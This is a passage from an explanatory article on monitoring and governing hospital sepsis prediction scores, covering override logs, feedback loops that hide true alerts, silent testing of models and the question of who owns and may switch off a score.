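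Unanswered alerts go to the charge nurse because nurses on one children's ward took nearly an hour or longer to respond to a quarter of the alarms from the busiest monitors. If staff answer nine alerts in ten, about 11 of the 114 alerts will reach the charge nurse. The alert threshold needs a local test because four health systems needed settings from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of cases. The threshold has two owners so that one is responsible for missed sepsis and the other for nursing time. The 12-hour suspension works like the permit an industrial plant uses to bypass a safety system, and it requires extra bedside checks and a note to the next shift.

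Staff also need to know what to do when a patient has no usable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its second model's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. Nurses can't infer anything about these patients from the absence of an alert, so they have to assess them as if the hospital had no score.

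### What 40 declined alerts can show

Suppose the ward's log contains 40 declined alerts, and 3 of those patients later had sepsis. This is too little data to show that the overrides were sound. The 7.5% sepsis rate is below the 10% cut-off above which treatment does more good than harm in the earlier example, but one more case would have put it exactly on the cut-off. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with this count, runs from about 2% to 20%. Even a nurse who declined alerts at random, when 14% of them were true, would see three or fewer cases in about one in six batches of 40.

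If the rate stayed at 7.5%, the hospital would need about 600 declined alerts before the top of the range fell below 10%. At 64 declined alerts per 1,000 patients, as in the earlier example, that would take more than 9,000 patients. Only a hospital as a whole can see that many, so a log is much better for testing a rule than for judging an individual nurse.

An override log, however large, shows how each patient did after staff accepted or declined the alert, but not how the same patient would have done after the opposite decision. If a nurse declines an alert and the patient goes without treatment or gets it late, for example, the hospital doesn't learn how that patient would have done with prompt treatment. It can't fill this gap by comparing patients whose alerts were accepted with those whose alerts were declined, because nurses tend to decline alerts for patients who look well.

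The definition of sepsis can also make overrides look more accurate than they were. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A septic patient whom everyone dismissed would therefore not be counted, so 3 in 40 may be too low. Accepting an alert can also make the alert look right, because the culture and antibiotics it prompts count toward the definition. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the second model went live, which is somewhat reassuring. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first model, which could have affected the earlier rates in the same way.

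Staff usually explain an override by choosing a reason from a menu, and they may choose whichever one closes the window fastest. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people who receive, design or approve pop-up alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Clinicians said they were more likely to click through an alert when busy with something important, such as admission orders. A menu can also give staff an incentive to choose particular answers. In San Diego, for example, the nurse's answer determined how long the alert stayed muted.

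The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of health systems and technology companies, recommends tracking these reasons anyway in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a template for sepsis models. A change in how staff respond may be a sign that the model has deteriorated. Tracking changes is a more sensible use of the menu than taking each answer at face value. Hasty clicking probably varies little from month to month, so a sudden rise in "no suspected infection" would deserve investigation even if many individual answers were careless.

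### When treatment hides a true alert

Accepted alerts are hard to judge because successful treatment can make a true alert look false. Lenert and colleagues warned in 2019 that the success of prognostic models would undermine them in this way. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure doesn't fall, and the prediction is recorded as an error.

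In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose that early treatment prevents sepsis in 6 of the 16 patients with true alerts. The hospital will then count 10 true alerts out of 114, or 9% instead of 14%. Since 9% is below the 10% cut-off, managers might withdraw the score even though the percentage fell because patients were treated successfully after alerts. The score's sensitivity would also seem to fall, from 80% (16 of 20) to 71% (10 of 14). Of the 886 patients without alerts, 4 would still have sepsis.

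Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. In simple terms, it adds the prevented cases back:

true positive predictive value = observed value + (cases prevented ÷ alerts).

Here that is 10/114 + 6/114, which restores the original 14%. Nobody can observe the 6 prevented cases, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it than before the launch. For instance, if staff used to treat 40 of every 1,000 patients and now treat 100, and treatment lowers each patient's chance of sepsis by 10 percentage points, the 60 extra treatments prevent 6 cases.

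In their simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, while the uncorrected positive predictive value was wrong by about 65% once the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. But the method works only for models that make one prediction per patient, whereas a typical sepsis score updates every 15 minutes. It also assumes that the model influences staff only through its alerts, which isn't true on a ward where anyone can look up the score. And the hospital needs a trustworthy estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from records in which sicker patients receive more treatment.

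A score can also do harm while remaining accurate, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) explains. If staff withheld intensive care from patients whom a score rated unlikely to survive, more of those patients would die and the score would look right. So accuracy alone, whether it falls or holds steady, doesn't prove whether a score has failed or is safe.

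Retraining a model on recent records can make this worse. HealthDay (2023) reports a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which retraining lowered a mortality model's specificity by 9% to 39%. This is probably because the newer records include patients whom the model's warnings had helped to save, so the retrained model gives their danger signs too little weight.

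### Checking the log against other evidence

The simplest remedy is for a clinician to read a sample of full patient records and decide who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues describe physician review as the standard that automated definitions only approximate. The sample should include both accepted and declined alerts. Reviewers should decide before they learn what the nurse did, because knowing could bias them.

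Random sampling is a poor way to find patients whom the score missed. If reviewers picked 100 of the 886 patients without alerts, they would more likely than not find none of the four with sepsis. They would do better to start with patients treated for sepsis or moved unexpectedly to intensive care, and check whether an alert came in time.

A hospital can also run a model silently, calculating scores that staff don't see. Hidden alerts don't prompt treatment, so they can't lead staff to prevent the predicted event and make a correct alert look false. Brigham usually does this for a few weeks, sometimes a month, before launching an alert. That is long enough to estimate the workload but may be too short to measure accuracy. If the silent period included 20 patients with sepsis and the model caught 16, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 56% to 94%.

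Running a model silently is harder once staff depend on its alerts. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues couldn't silence Epic's first and second models at the same time, because staff relied on the alerts for patient care. Instead, they kept the first model running silently after the second took over, which allowed a direct comparison of the two. CHAI also recommends using a silent period to measure a harm that a count of true alerts leaves out, by comparing how many patients with false alerts receive intravenous antibiotics when staff can see the alerts and when they can't.

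The strongest check is to hide alerts for a random share of patients, either permanently or at intervals. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes ethically difficult once alerts are part of normal care, because patients without them may be at greater risk. A hospital could limit the risk by randomising only patients near the threshold. In the example, moving from the higher threshold to the middle one adds 53 alerts, 4 of them true. Hiding half of these would leave about two patients with sepsis in every 1,000 without an alert, in a group where it is unclear whether the alerts are worth answering. But the trial would need many thousands of patients and would provide little information about those with very high scores.

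### Hospitals that withdrew or retuned a score

The University of Michigan's clinical AI committee decided to pause Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that, at Michigan and elsewhere, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose 43% over that period, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

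Digital Health Insights attributes the withdrawal to false alerts. However, the study of 24 hospitals didn't measure accuracy. The hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The rise in alerts therefore can't show whether the model had got worse, though it did give the nurses good reason to complain.

Counting alerts is still a useful early check, because a hospital can do it without knowing who had sepsis. Suppose the 24 hospitals had agreed to review the model if more than 12% of patients had an alert each day. On average, they passed that limit in the third week after their first COVID-19 case, and Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth. A limit set in advance might have started the review a little earlier, without waiting for nurses to complain. Passing the limit should lead to a review rather than an automatic shutdown, since a rise in alerts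 may mean that more patients need help.

Other hospitals have replaced or adjusted a score instead of going without one. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied tuned Epic's second model on their own past patients before it replaced the first. The hospital in *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* had tried a rule-based alert and an early screening process. The alert's designers overestimated its performance, and the screening process produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The hospital chose the next model's threshold to avoid alert fatigue, accepting a sensitivity of 76% instead of its 80% target.

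Some revisions don't require a new threshold for every patient. Khan and Schnipper suggest suppressing a sepsis alert once a clinician has ordered tests that show they already know about the problem. They also suggest letting clinicians change the blood-pressure setting for a patient with severe heart failure whose pressure is always around 90/50. This would give bedside clinicians limited authority to set the threshold, so the next shift would need to see who changed the setting and why.

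### Who should own the score

American guidance asks hospitals to assign these responsibilities but mostly lets them decide who holds each one. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) calls for a formal governance structure, a designated leader with technical expertise and regular reports to the hospital's board. It also recommends that hospitals identify who monitors each tool, test the tool on local patients, agree with the supplier on how to report problems and updates, and report safety events confidentially to an independent organisation. It doesn't specify who may override a tool's output or switch the tool off.

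CHAI's sepsis template is more specific about what to measure. It calls for limits that trigger a model update and a contact to whom clinicians can report faults. But it leaves the responsible party blank under each measure, so a hospital that completes the form has to decide whether it or the developer will do the monitoring. Assigning the monitoring is useful only if the person named has the time and data to do it.

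*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) recommends a named clinical owner and an oversight body, and says the hospital should keep its own record of which version of the tool is running. Its possible reasons for reassessing a tool include harmful treatment that follows from the output and a growing burden of false positives. IHI, a healthcare quality institute, also wants limits that trigger a formal review of whether to keep a tool. It warns that hospitals can't yet buy ready-made software for continuous monitoring, so most rely on manual audits.

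A hospital should agree on these limits before launch because alerts are hard to change or retire afterwards, as the Brigham interviews show. An information systems team there meets monthly to review pop-up alerts that staff rarely accept, usually 1% of the time or less. It takes some of them back to the committees that approved them, which are often reluctant to change or retire them. The hospital has thousands of alerts and retires zero to two a month.

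A 1% limit would also miss a poor sepsis score. If 5% of its alerts were true and staff accepted exactly those, the score would fall below the 10% cut-off but never be discussed at the monthly meeting. One information systems employee called an alert "really good" if staff accepted it 20% of the time. Several interviewees said the hospital's administration judged an alert by whether it fired as designed, while clinicians cared whether it changed a patient's care. One clinician said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

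The committees have some reason to be cautious. A governance member described colleagues' fear that without a pop-up, somebody would miss something and the hospital would face a safety incident or a citation from the Joint Commission. The Joint Commission has also warned hospitals about alarm fatigue, but an inspector can notice a missing alert more easily than an unnecessary one. The risk of removing an alert therefore falls on different people from those who have to answer it.

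These findings come from one hospital, and only about 5% of the people invited took part. The interviews ended in March 2024, so Brigham may have changed its process since. But the same conflict could arise wherever the group that asks for an alert can also block its removal. Requiring the threshold's owners to consult that group, without giving it a veto, would avoid that conflict.

The hospital could also give every alert an expiry date, so that its owners have to justify keeping it. The software could switch off a minor reminder if nobody renewed it. Switching off a sepsis score this way would be dangerous, because a cancelled meeting could leave nurses without alerts they had come to rely on. An overdue review of the sepsis score should go to the executive responsible for clinical software, while the alerts keep running.

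In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, and CHAI published detailed playbooks on governance. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that the certification covers how a hospital manages its AI but doesn't validate individual tools. A certified hospital still has to test its own sepsis score and decide who can turn it off overnight.
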